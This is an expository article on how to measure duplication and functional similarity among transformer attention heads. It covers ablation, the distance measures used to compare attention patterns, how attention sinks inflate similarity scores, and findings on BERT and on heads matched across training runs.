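# Measuring duplication and functional similarity among attention heads

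## What an attention head computes, and four senses in which two heads can be the same

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention heads move information from one token position to another. Each layer runs several heads in parallel on the same input. The first transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), had eight heads in each layer. GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers still use as a test bed, has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers.

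Many of these heads look alike. Michel and colleagues (2019) and Voita and colleagues, in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), removed many heads from trained models with little loss of performance, which led to the suspicion that some heads are duplicates.

One reason to measure similarity between heads is to save computation, since a model could compute just one of two heads that do the same job. *HydraHead* (2026) sorts the heads of the language model Qwen3-1.7B into those that matter for long texts and those that are replaceable, and finds both kinds within the same layers. The other reason is that researchers who trace how a model performs a task want a complete list of the parts involved, and redundant parts make that list harder to get right. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence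 about two people. Its account includes 26 heads, some of which take over only when the researchers disable others.

Whether similar-looking heads are interchangeable or contribute distinct information depends a good deal on which part of the head's computation one compares.

### One head, step by step

At each layer, every token position has a vector of $d$ numbers, its residual stream. The heads read from that vector and add their results back to it. The vector at position $i$ is $x_i$, and $X$ is the $n \times d$ matrix that stacks the vectors of all $n$ tokens. A head has four matrices of learned weights: $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, each of size $d \times d_h$, and $W_O$, of size $d_h \times d$. The head dimension $d_h$ is much smaller than $d$. Vaswani and colleagues used $d_h = 64$ and $d = 512$.

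The head first computes a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$ and a key $k_i = x_i W_K$ for each position. The dot product of a query with a key is a score for how well the two positions match. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

The matrix $A$ is the head's attention pattern, and its row $i$ gives how much position $i$ attends to each position. The scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$ because a dot product of two $d_h$-dimensional vectors with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1 has variance $d_h$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would make the softmax's gradient almost zero. In a model that predicts the next token, a mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so their weights are zero.

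Next the head computes a value $v_j = x_j W_V$ for each position, averages the values with the weights in $A$, and maps the average back to $d$ dimensions:

$$c_i = \Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

This vector is the head contribution, the thing the head actually adds to the residual stream at position $i$.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote these steps in a form that most later work on heads has taken over. The four weight matrices act only in pairs, so two products describe the head completely: the query-key matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$ and the output-value matrix $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$. With $C$ for the contributions at all positions,

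$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{X W_{QK} X^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad C = A\, X\, W_{OV}$$

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) describes QK as where information comes from and OV as what information moves. The two are separable in that, when the attention pattern $A$ is held fixed, the head's contribution is a linear function of $X$.

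The original formulation joins the heads' averaged values end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives the same result as letting each head write separately and adding up:

$$\text{attention output of the layer} = C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_H$$

Later layers receive only this sum, so their input is the same whether one head writes 3 units in some direction and another writes 1, or both write 2.

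### Taking a head away

Because the heads' contributions add, a researcher can remove one, which is called ablation, and leave the rest of the layer alone. Zero ablation replaces the contribution with a vector of zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of reference texts. Wang and colleagues preferred the mean because zero is arbitrary and later parts of the model may rely on a head's average output as a constant. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average and a variation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. So a head that writes the same vector on every text can look important under zero ablation and useless under mean ablation.

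How much this matters in practice seems to vary. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, split the damage from an ablation into deletion (the loss of what the component supplied about this particular input) and spoofing (the confusion that the replacement value causes downstream). To keep spoofing small, they used gradient descent to find the constant that does the least damage. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, this constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component (attention heads and feed-forward blocks together), and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of what zero ablation measured there was spoofing. In contrast, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five heads that matter most for grade-school maths problems from Llama-3.1-8B caused a drop of 40.6%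 with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, which is hardly a difference given the spread between runs. A claim that a head can be removed is therefore incomplete without the ablation method.

One also needs a measure of what changed. Accuracy on a benchmark is the obvious one, but it moves only when the model's chosen answer moves. KL divergence is finer. If $P$ is the intact model's probability distribution over the next token and $Q$ the distribution after the ablation, then

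$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the intact model gives 70% to one token and 30% to another, and the ablated model gives them 60% and 40%. The first token is still the more likely one, but the divergence is about 0.022 (with natural logarithms). An ablation that shifts the probabilities the other way, to 80% and 20%, gives about 0.028. The divergence measures how much the predictions change but not in which direction, so two heads whose removal produces the same divergence may have opposite effects.

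### Four senses of sameness

Given all this, "these two heads are the same" can mean at least four things:

- They have the same pattern: their matrices $A$ agree, so each position reads from the others in the same proportions.
- They have the same contribution: their matrices $C$ agree, so they write the same vectors.
- They have the same weights up to a change of basis: $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ agree, even if the four underlying matrices do not.
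- They have the same effect: putting one head's contribution in place of the other's leaves the model's predictions where they were.

A small example distinguishes the first two senses. It has three tokens and a two-dimensional residual stream, with $x_1 = (2, 0)$, $x_2 = (2, 1)$ and $x_3 = (5, 1)$, and we compare only what two heads write at the third position. Both heads read the first coordinate and ignore the second. Head A writes what it reads into the first coordinate, and head B writes it into the second. In a second version of the example, head B writes into the same coordinate as head A but has a different attention pattern.

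| Head | Weights on the three tokens | Weighted average it reads | Vector it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.3 | (2.3, 0) |
| B | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.3 | (0, 2.3) |
| B, changed | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2.3 | (2.3, 0) |

A and the original B have identical attention patterns but write vectors at right angles to each other. A and the changed B write the same vector even though they attend mainly to different tokens, because each head computes equal values for tokens 1 and 2, and moving attention weight between them therefore doesn't change the output.

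Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that when a text is long enough relative to the head dimension, other attention patterns always give the same output, except in extreme cases such as a head that puts all its weight on one token. The $n$ value vectors span at most $d_h$ dimensions, so when $n$ exceeds $d_h$, some of them are linear combinations of others. There are then at least $n - d_h$ independent ways to shift the weights without changing the weighted average. The shifted weights must still sum to one, which removes at most one of these and leaves at least $n - d_h - 1$. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough shift keeps them positive. In the example, $n$ is 3 and the heads read a single number, which leaves one possible shift, the swap between tokens 1 and 2. With 64-dimensional heads and a text of a thousand tokens, there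 are more than 900.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) responds with a stricter definition, under which an alternative pattern counts only if the head's own queries and keys could produce it. This restriction is fair when asking what one head's pattern explains. It is less convincing when comparing two heads, because the second head has its own queries and keys, and we can run the model to check whether that head produces the alternative pattern.

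Weights are compared up to a change of basis because the individual matrices are partly arbitrary. For any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $M$, replacing $W_V$ with $W_V M$ and $W_O$ with $M^{-1} W_O$ leaves the product $W_{OV}$ unchanged. The head therefore behaves exactly as before, even though every entry of both matrices may be different. The same applies to queries and keys. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem that ordinarily no other change to a head's weights preserves its function. If two attention layers compute the same function on every possible input, all their weight matrices have full rank, and no two heads within a layer share a QK matrix, then the layers have the same number of heads and differ only in the order of the heads and in such changes of basis. Applied to layers with a single head, the theorem implies that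 two heads which write the same thing on every possible input have the same weights up to a change of basis. Agreement on a sample of texts is a much weaker condition, as the three tokens above show.

Many current models use rotary position encoding, which inserts a rotation between query and key that depends on the distance between the two tokens. Tran and colleagues show that most changes of basis no longer cancel in these models. On the query-key side, the only changes that still cancel are those that rotate and rescale each of the two-dimensional planes in which the encoding acts. Two heads can therefore share $W_{QK}$ and still attend differently to tokens some distance away.

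The theorem excludes heads that share a QK matrix. Two such heads have identical patterns on every input, so their contributions sum to $A X (W_{OV}^1 + W_{OV}^2)$. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) uses this to put a layer into a standard form. It merges heads with identical score matrices into one head with a single pattern by summing their value matrices, and drops the merged head if the sum is zero. The merger is exact, but it doesn't mean that either head was superfluous, because the summed matrix can have rank up to $2d_h$, which is more than one head of the original width can hold.

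The fourth sense, sameness of effect, can hold when all the others fail. The vectors from A and the original B are at right angles, but if the rest of the model uses only the sum of the two coordinates, (2.3, 0) and (0, 2.3) have the same effect. Conversely, two heads in the same layer that write the same vector on some input have the same effect on that input, because later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs. Heads in different layers can write the same vector and still differ in effect, because the layers in between read the earlier head's output but not the later head's.

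The literature also uses "redundant" for relations other than these four. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) records the length of each head's output vector over a 100-token response and estimates how much information two such series share. This estimate depends only on how strongly the heads are active over time. It can't detect that A and the original B, which both write a vector of length 2.3, write in different directions.

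### Removable heads and substitutable heads

A head is removable if ablating it barely changes the model's output. Removability often isn't a sign of duplication, since the head may simply be doing nothing. The most common explanation for an idle head involves an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives large weight whatever the text is about. If the value at the sink is close to zero, a head that puts nearly all its weight there writes nearly nothing.

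Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, looked for idle heads in 14 language models. They scored heads in twelve ways, set the outputs of the lowest-scoring heads for each input to zero, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On average, they could zero about 12% of heads and stay within 1% of the original accuracy. Selecting heads by their attention to the first token found fewer than 5%. The most reliable sign of an idle head was a small output compared with the other heads in its layer, which can be measured without looking for a similar head. Two idle heads trivially make the same contribution, but neither has a function for the other to take over.

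A head can also be removable because another component compensates for its loss. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how two heads that perform the same function can both look unimportant, because removing either one has little effect while removing both has a large one. Ablating one head at a time cannot distinguish this pair from two idle heads.

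A head is substitutable if ablating it changes the output and another head can undo the change. In the example, suppose A and the changed B both write (2.3, 0) and the model depends on their total of 4.6. Removing B damages the output, but doubling what A writes restores it completely. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores substitutability as the share of the damage that a rescaled substitute repairs, and leaves the score undefined when removing the head does almost no damage.

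Whether one head can replace another also depends on the input. If we change the second token to $x_2 = (4, 1)$, A reads an average of 2.9 and the changed B reads 3.5. The layer's total is then 6.4, but doubling A gives only 5.8. A different factor would give the right total for this text, but we would need to know the factor for every text in advance.

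## Comparing attention patterns

The attention pattern is the easiest part of a head to compare. Every head spreads its weights over the same tokens, so we can compare two heads' patterns entry by entry, even if the heads are in different layers or separately trained models. Much of the early evidence for duplicate heads comes from such comparisons.

### Distances between two rows

For two heads at one token position, let $p$ be the first head's row, $q$ the second head's row and $n$ the number of tokens. Researchers mostly use five measures.

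Cosine similarity treats the rows as vectors and measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(p, q) = \frac{\sum_j p_j q_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation does the same after subtracting each row's mean, which is always $1/n$ because the weights sum to one:

$$r(p, q) = \frac{\sum_j (p_j - \frac{1}{n})(q_j - \frac{1}{n})}{\sqrt{\sum_j (p_j - \frac{1}{n})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (q_j - \frac{1}{n})^2}}$$

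It is the only one of the five that changes when we add tokens that neither head attends to, such as masked later positions.

The total variation distance is the share of the weight that we would have to move to turn one row into the other:

$$TV(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_j |p_j - q_j|$$

The Jensen-Shannon distance uses the KL divergence to compare each row with the average of the two, $m = (p + q)/2$:

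$$JS(p, q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(q \,\|\, m)}$$

The Jensen-Shannon distance ranges from 0 to 1 when computed with base-2 logarithms. Some papers instead use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of this distance.

The Bhattacharyya coefficient is 1 for identical rows and 0 for rows that have no token in common:

$$BC(p, q) = \sum_j \sqrt{p_j q_j}$$

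*On Attention Redundancy* (Bian, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used all of these except total variation. To make them comparable, it converted each similarity into a distance between 0 and 1: $1 - \cos$, $(1 - r)/2$ and $1 - BC$.

Which heads count as alike can depend on the measure. Suppose two heads, the overlapping pair, have the rows (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so they attend to the same three tokens in nearly the same proportions. Two other heads, the sink pair, have the rows (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1), where the first token is an attention sink.

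For the overlapping pair, the average row is (0.65, 0.25, 0.1). The two rows diverge from it by 0.0105 and 0.0096 bits. Their mean is 0.0100, and the square root of that is the Jensen-Shannon distance, 0.10. For the sink pair, the average row is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The first token adds nothing to either divergence, because both heads give it the same weight. The other token that each head attends to adds $0.1 \times \log_2(0.1/0.05) = 0.1$, so both divergences are 0.1 bits and the distance is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.32.

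| Measure | Overlapping pair | Sink pair | Overlapping pair, first token dropped | Sink pair, first token dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.968 | 0.979 | 1 | −1 |
| Total variation distance | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Bhattacharyya coefficient | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.996 | 0 |

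In the last two columns we drop the first token and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. The sink pair then has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which share nothing. (The Pearson correlations in these columns mean little, since with two tokens they can only be 1 or −1.)

With the first token included, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation are higher for the sink pair than for the overlapping pair. Total variation is the same for both pairs. Only the Jensen-Shannon distance and the Bhattacharyya coefficient show the overlapping pair as more similar. Cosine does badly because it multiplies weights together, so the largest ones dominate.

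More generally, suppose two heads both give a sink the weight $s$ and put the rest on disjoint sets of tokens. Their total variation distance is $1 - s$, their Jensen-Shannon distance is $\sqrt{1 - s}$, and their cosine is at least $s^2 / (s^2 + (1-s)^2)$. With 70% of the weight on the sink, the distances are 0.30 and 0.55 and the cosine is at least 0.84, even though the two patterns overlap only at the sink.

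### From rows to a score for two heads

A text of $n$ tokens gives $n$ rows per head, so a comparison of two heads has to average over rows. Bian and colleagues averaged over the tokens of a sentence and then over 1,000 inputs, which weights each sentence equally. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, averaged the Pearson correlation and the Jensen-Shannon divergence over all the words in a corpus, which gives longer sentences more weight.

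An average over tokens can hide a rare but complete difference between heads. If two heads have identical attention patterns on 90% of tokens and attend to entirely different positions on the other 10%, their mean total variation distance is only 0.1. This matters for heads that perform a specialized function on few tokens.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, skipped the rows. They flattened each pattern into one long vector, computed a single cosine for each prompt and averaged over prompts:

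$$\cos(A, A') = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} A'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}'^{\,2}}}$$

Here rows with concentrated attention count for much more than rows with diffuse attention. If both heads put all their weight on the same token, that row adds 1 to the numerator. If both spread their weight evenly over the same 100 tokens, the row adds 0.01, although the heads agree exactly in both cases.

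The flattened cosine also cannot fall to zero in models with a causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head has the same first row, (1, 0, 0, ...). This row adds 1 to the numerator, and each factor in the denominator is at most $\sqrt{n}$, so the cosine for a text of $n$ tokens is at least $1/n$, which is 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for fifty.

Heads in different layers or models have no natural pairing, so researchers usually match each head with the most similar candidate. They average the similarity scores over texts before choosing, so a head keeps the same match for every text. Taking the maximum raises the score, and more candidates raise it further.

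### Measures on the whole matrix

Bian and colleagues also used three measures that take in the whole $n \times n$ pattern at once.

Distance correlation compares how the rows of each pattern differ among themselves. For the first head, compute the distance $a_{kl}$ between rows $k$ and $l$ for every pair of tokens. Then subtract the mean of row $k$ and the mean of column $l$ from each entry and add back the overall mean, which gives $\alpha_{kl}$. Do the same for the second head to get $\alpha'_{kl}$. Then

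$$dCor = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k,l} \alpha_{kl}\,\alpha'_{kl}}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,l} \alpha_{kl}^2 \sum_{k,l} \alpha_{kl}'^{\,2}}}}$$

The Procrustes coefficient measures how well one pattern fits the other after the best possible rotation, reflection and rescaling. Let $\tilde{A}$ and $\tilde{A}'$ be the two patterns with each column's mean subtracted. The coefficient is

$$PC = \frac{\|\tilde{A}^\top \tilde{A}'\|_*}{\|\tilde{A}\|_F\,\|\tilde{A}'\|_F}$$

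where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Canonical correlation analysis looks for the weighted sum of columns in one pattern that correlates best with a weighted sum of columns in the other, then for the next best, and so on. A common summary of the resulting correlations $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_k$ is the mean of their squares, which one can compute from the covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of the columns ($\Sigma^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse):

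$$CC = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i^2 = \frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_{AA}^{+}\,\Sigma_{AA'}\,\Sigma_{A'A'}^{+}\,\Sigma_{A'A}\right)$$

All three produce one number per text, so the only averaging left is over texts.

The whole-matrix measures show whether two heads distinguish the same tokens from one another. Unlike the row measures, they don't show whether the heads attend to the same places, which is what having the same pattern means. For example, in a text of three tokens, one head might attend from each token to itself, while another attends from token 1 to token 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1. The two never attend to the same token from the same position, so every row distance except the one based on Pearson correlation is at its maximum. But within each pattern any two rows are equally far apart, so the distance correlation is 1. The other two coefficients are also 1,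 because reordering the columns turns one pattern into the other.

Canonical correlation has a further problem with square matrices. If both patterns have full rank, the columns of each span the space of mean-free vectors of length $n$, so all the correlations are 1 regardless of how the heads behave. Small dimensions must be discarded first, and the result depends on how many are removed. Wu and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by comparing whole layers instead of single heads. Their matrices have one row for each pair of words and one column for each head, so there are far more rows than columns.

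### What the measures found in BERT

Most of the early results concern BERT, a language model from 2018 that reads a text in both directions. Its base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. Each input starts with a special token, and each text within the input ends with a separator token.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (*What Does BERT Look At?*, 2019) measured the distance between every two heads in BERT by summing the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their attention distributions over the tokens in the data. They then placed the 144 heads on a two-dimensional map that matches these distances as closely as possible. Heads from the same layer were often near each other, and several clusters corresponded to a recognisable behaviour, such as attending to the next token. The similarity within layers surprised them somewhat, because earlier work had improved machine translation by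 pushing heads to behave differently. They suggested that the cause might be dropout, which sets random parts of a network to zero during training. BERT's training applied dropout to attention weights, which could make a spare copy of a head useful.

Bian and colleagues studied the full 144 by 144 matrix of distances between heads, using inputs from eight language-understanding tasks. Heads in the same or neighbouring layers were more similar than heads in distant layers. By the row measures, the layers formed three clusters: the first four, the middle six and the last two. The whole-matrix measures gave less distinct clusters, with the middle ten layers fairly close together. How the layers cluster therefore depends on the type of measure, although measures of the same type agreed well.

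The matrix barely changed when they fine-tuned BERT (trained it further on a particular task). When the task was judging whether sentences are grammatical, the mean absolute change was 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Wu and colleagues compared each layer's attention patterns before and after fine-tuning and found that the top layers changed considerably more than the bottom ones. The two results are compatible, since all the heads can change while the distances between them stay about the same, and a mean over all pairs of heads can hide changes in a couple of layers.

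Bian and colleagues also tested the dropout explanation. They trained BERT-style models from scratch with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9 and computed the mean distance between heads on 1,000 sentences. By distance correlation, the heads became steadily more similar as dropout increased. By the Jensen-Shannon distance, they became more similar up to a rate of 0.2, then less similar, then much more similar at the highest rates. Between rates of roughly 0.2 and 0.7, the two measures gave opposite trends for the same models.

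This may happen because heads come to differentiate tokens in the same way while attending to different positions, as in the three-token example. For a wide range of dropout rates, dropout makes heads redundant by one measure but not by the other. Dropout on the attention weights, the originally suspected cause, had less effect than dropout on the layers that combine the heads' outputs.

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) compared heads' attention patterns across layers in *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers*. They measured similarity as 1 minus the total variation distance, averaged over rows and then over 10,000 examples (a million examples gave similar results). For each head, they found the most similar head in another layer. Neighbouring layers were the most similar. In a BERT model with 24 layers of 16 heads, the best-matched head in a layer typically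 had a similarity of about 0.8 to its closest match in the previous layer. The fifth-worst-matched head had about 0.6, and the worst had less than 0.5. Similarities were even higher in a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image as tokens. The researchers concluded that the model repeatedly computes much the same patterns, and they built a model that copies patterns from earlier layers instead.

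To show that this similarity is not built into the architecture, they proved a lemma about random heads. Let $\tilde{A}_1$ and $\tilde{A}_2$ be the score matrices of two heads before the softmax, computed from the same input with independent random weights that have mean zero. Then for every entry

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{A}_1 - \tilde{A}_2)_{ij}^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{A}_1)_{ij}^2\big]$$

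This follows from expanding the square. The two squared terms have equal expectations, and the cross term has expectation zero because the heads are independent and have mean zero.

The lemma is about attention scores, but the similarity results are about attention patterns, so the lemma establishes less than it seems to. Suppose one random head gives two tokens the scores 0.1 and −0.1, and another gives them −0.1 and 0.1. The scores are opposite, but the softmax turns them into the rows (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), which have a similarity of 0.9. Random heads with small weights attend almost evenly to all tokens, so their patterns are nearly identical.

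Their experiment is better evidence. They trained one six-layer model on Wikipedia and another on random data, then measured how similar each model's heads were on both kinds of text. The Wikipedia model's heads were more similar in both cases. The training data affected similarity more than the input text did, so training on real language seems to produce the similarity.

### How sinks inflate similarity

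None of these scores excludes attention sinks, and BERT has strong ones. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator tokens. If attention were even, a token that occurs twice in a 128-token text would receive only about 1/64 of it.

Clark and colleagues considered whether separators collect information about the text that other heads then use. If so, the separators should themselves attend broadly, but in the heads that attend to separators, more than 90% of the separators' own attention also goes to separators. Clark and colleagues proposed that a head attends to a separator when the head's function doesn't apply to the current word. For example, one head in layer 8 attends from direct objects to their verbs, and from most words that aren't nouns to a separator. They also computed how much the model's loss would change with a small change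 in each attention weight. From layer 5 on, changing the weights on separators would barely affect the loss.

A shared separator puts a lower limit on similarity. One minus the total variation distance equals the overlap $\sum_j \min(p_j, q_j)$, which is at least the smaller of the two heads' weights on the separator. Two heads that each put 60% of their weight on the same separator therefore have a similarity of at least 0.6, about what Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured for the fifth-worst head in a layer. Their results may also reflect real duplication in the other 40%, but we can't determine this from the scores alone.

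Sinks are just as common in newer models. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, scored each head in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B by its average attention to the start token. They then removed heads one at a time by zero ablation and measured accuracy on the MMLU exam. Removing a high-scoring head rarely changed accuracy, while removing a low-scoring one sometimes lowered it. The high-scoring heads were mostly in the deeper layers, although Llama also had some in its early layers, where removing them occasionally lowered accuracy.

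The high-scoring heads have nearly identical patterns and each can be removed, so they look like duplicates even if they are only idle. But at least some of them do something that matters in a long calculation. When Sok and colleagues removed the highest-scoring eighth of the heads from Qwen3-4B, its average accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.9% to 64.3%, but its accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. A head that attends to a sink from most positions can still do useful work from the others, as the verb-finding head in BERT does.

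The obvious correction is to drop the sink from each row and rescale the rest, as in the table above. This has two difficulties, the first of which is finding all the sinks. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) points out that punctuation marks can act as local sinks. Some recent models have an explicit sink, an extra learned parameter that can absorb unwanted attention, but *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested such a sink and found that the first token remained the main sink in several heads. So one would have to identify sinks separately for each model, and probably for each head.

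Rescaling can also magnify noise. If a head puts 99% of its weight on the sink in some row, rescaling multiplies the remaining weights by 100, and a row that hardly affected the head's output then counts as much as any other. It seems better to report the weight each head puts on sinks separately from the similarity of the remaining weights, and to count rows with little remaining weight for less.

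### What similarity on random tokens implies

Bian and colleagues also fed BERT 1,000 sequences of random tokens. The resulting matrix of distances between heads correlated highly with the matrices from real tasks. They took this to mean that redundancy doesn't depend on the task, and used random sequences to choose which heads to prune.

One explanation is that many heads attend by position alone, for example to the previous token. Such a head has the same pattern on any text, so its similarity to other heads carries over from one text to another. Another explanation is that the heads share an attention sink. Bian and colleagues favoured this explanation, citing the special tokens that BERT's input format adds.

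Many heads attend mostly to nearby tokens or to special tokens. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) averages each head's pattern over many inputs to get one constant matrix per head. About 90% of these matrices have a diagonal pattern, in which tokens attend mostly to themselves or their neighbours. About 40% of heads put most of their weight on the special tokens, and the two groups overlap. Whether a token becomes an attention sink, drawing a large share of the attention, depends more on how early it appears in the text than on its meaning. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes an experiment that inserts one fixed token at a chosen position during training. At position 2, the inserted token replaced the first token as the sink, but when it was placed beyond about position 16, the first token became the sink again.

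Similarity on random tokens is good evidence of similarity everywhere for heads that attend by fixed position, but it is less informative for heads that respond to content, because random tokens mostly remove that content. In the same layer as the head that finds verbs, Clark and colleagues found a head that links words like "the" to their nouns with 94% accuracy. Random tokens contain few real objects or noun phrases. If both heads attend to the separators when these are absent, they will look like copies of each other on random input only because they share that default, even though they have different functions on real text.

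The high correlation between Bian and colleagues' matrices doesn't show which kind of head dominates. A correlation over 144 by 144 entries depends heavily on the broad difference between near and distant layers, which could persist even if random tokens made many individual pairs of heads more similar. To separate the explanations, one could subtract each head's constant matrix from its pattern, remove the sinks, and check whether the remaining patterns are still similar across heads. Texts made of one repeated token might also help, because *Attention Needs to Focus* reports that repetition changes the sink pattern considerably, while attention to the previous token could remain.

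A head can still be useful when its attention pattern is completely fixed. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) replaces the patterns of selected heads with fixed averages during training. Those heads no longer compute attention scores, but their output still depends on the input because they mix the values of the current text.

### Matching heads across training runs

Attention patterns are convenient for testing whether a model retrained from a different random initialization ends up with the same heads. The two models may use different bases for their residual streams, but their attention patterns are over the same tokens.

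Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 next-token prediction models across 26 designs. Most designs were small, with 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, and with or without feed-forward blocks. They trained each small design 50 times on 2 billion tokens. The largest had the shape of GPT-2 small, and they trained it five times with each of two optimisers on 9 billion tokens.

They picked one run as the anchor. For each of its heads, they looked in the same layer of another run for the head with the highest flattened cosine, averaged over 100 short prompts. The head's stability is the mean of these best matches over all $N - 1$ other runs:

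$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{\text{other runs}} \max_{h'} \overline{\cos}(A_h, A_{h'})$$

In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, mean stability was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose towards the end. The other deep models had a similar dip in the middle layers, and it was larger in deeper models. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly. The best match for most heads was still at the same depth, though for heads in the middle layers it was more often in a neighbouring layer.

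Within a single model, they measured what they call commonness, the average similarity of a head to the $H$ heads in its layer:

$$C_h = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h'=1}^{H} \overline{\cos}(A_h, A_{h'})$$

The sum includes the head itself, which adds $1/H$ to every score (0.125 with 8 heads and 0.0625 with 16). This doesn't affect comparisons between layers of the same model, but to compare models with different numbers of heads, we can remove this term by computing $(H C_h - 1)/(H - 1)$. Commonness was lowest in the middle layers, so the heads there were the most distinct from each other and the hardest to find again in another run.

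These two findings are related, because the matching allows several heads to choose the same partner. If all the heads in a layer attend mainly to the start token in every run, any head matches any other, and both commonness and stability are close to 1. High scores like these do not show that two runs learned the same set of specialised heads. The software that Bali and colleagues used adds a start token to each prompt by default, and the flattened cosine includes the attention weight on it. I expect the stability of 1.0 in the first layer comes from simple patterns shared by many heads, but only a comparison without the attention sinks could confirm that.

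Prompt length also affects stability. When Bali and colleagues cut the same 20 prompts to lengths between 5 and 50 words, stability was much lower for the longer versions. They attribute this to the greater variety of interactions between tokens in longer texts. Part of the drop must come from the measure itself, since its floor of $1/n$ falls from about 0.2 to about 0.02 over that range. A stability score therefore means little without the prompt length.

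Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. Bali and colleagues list 26 correlations, but the eight for two-layer models are uninformative because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. The other 18 are all negative, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. Larger query weights produce larger attention scores and thus sharper patterns, and two sharp rows that peak on different tokens have a much lower cosine similarity than two diffuse ones. So a layer could score as less stable just because its heads attend more sharply.

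Switching the optimiser from Adam to AdamW, which keeps weights small by shrinking them a little at every step, made heads clearly more stable in the 8-layer and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward blocks. The models' predictions were about equally good with either optimiser, so models can perform similarly even when their heads differ considerably in how well they agree across runs. The residual stream agreed better across runs than the heads did, but Bali and colleagues measured it with CKA, a similarity measure for sets of vectors, whose values are not on the same scale as a cosine between patterns.

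Finally, they tested whether the more stable heads are also more important. They zero-ablated each head in the anchor model, recorded the rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text), and correlated this rise with stability within each layer. The correlations were small and noisy, as expected with only 8 to 16 heads per layer, but they tended to be negative, more so in deeper layers. If anything, removing a head did more damage when that head was harder to find in other runs.

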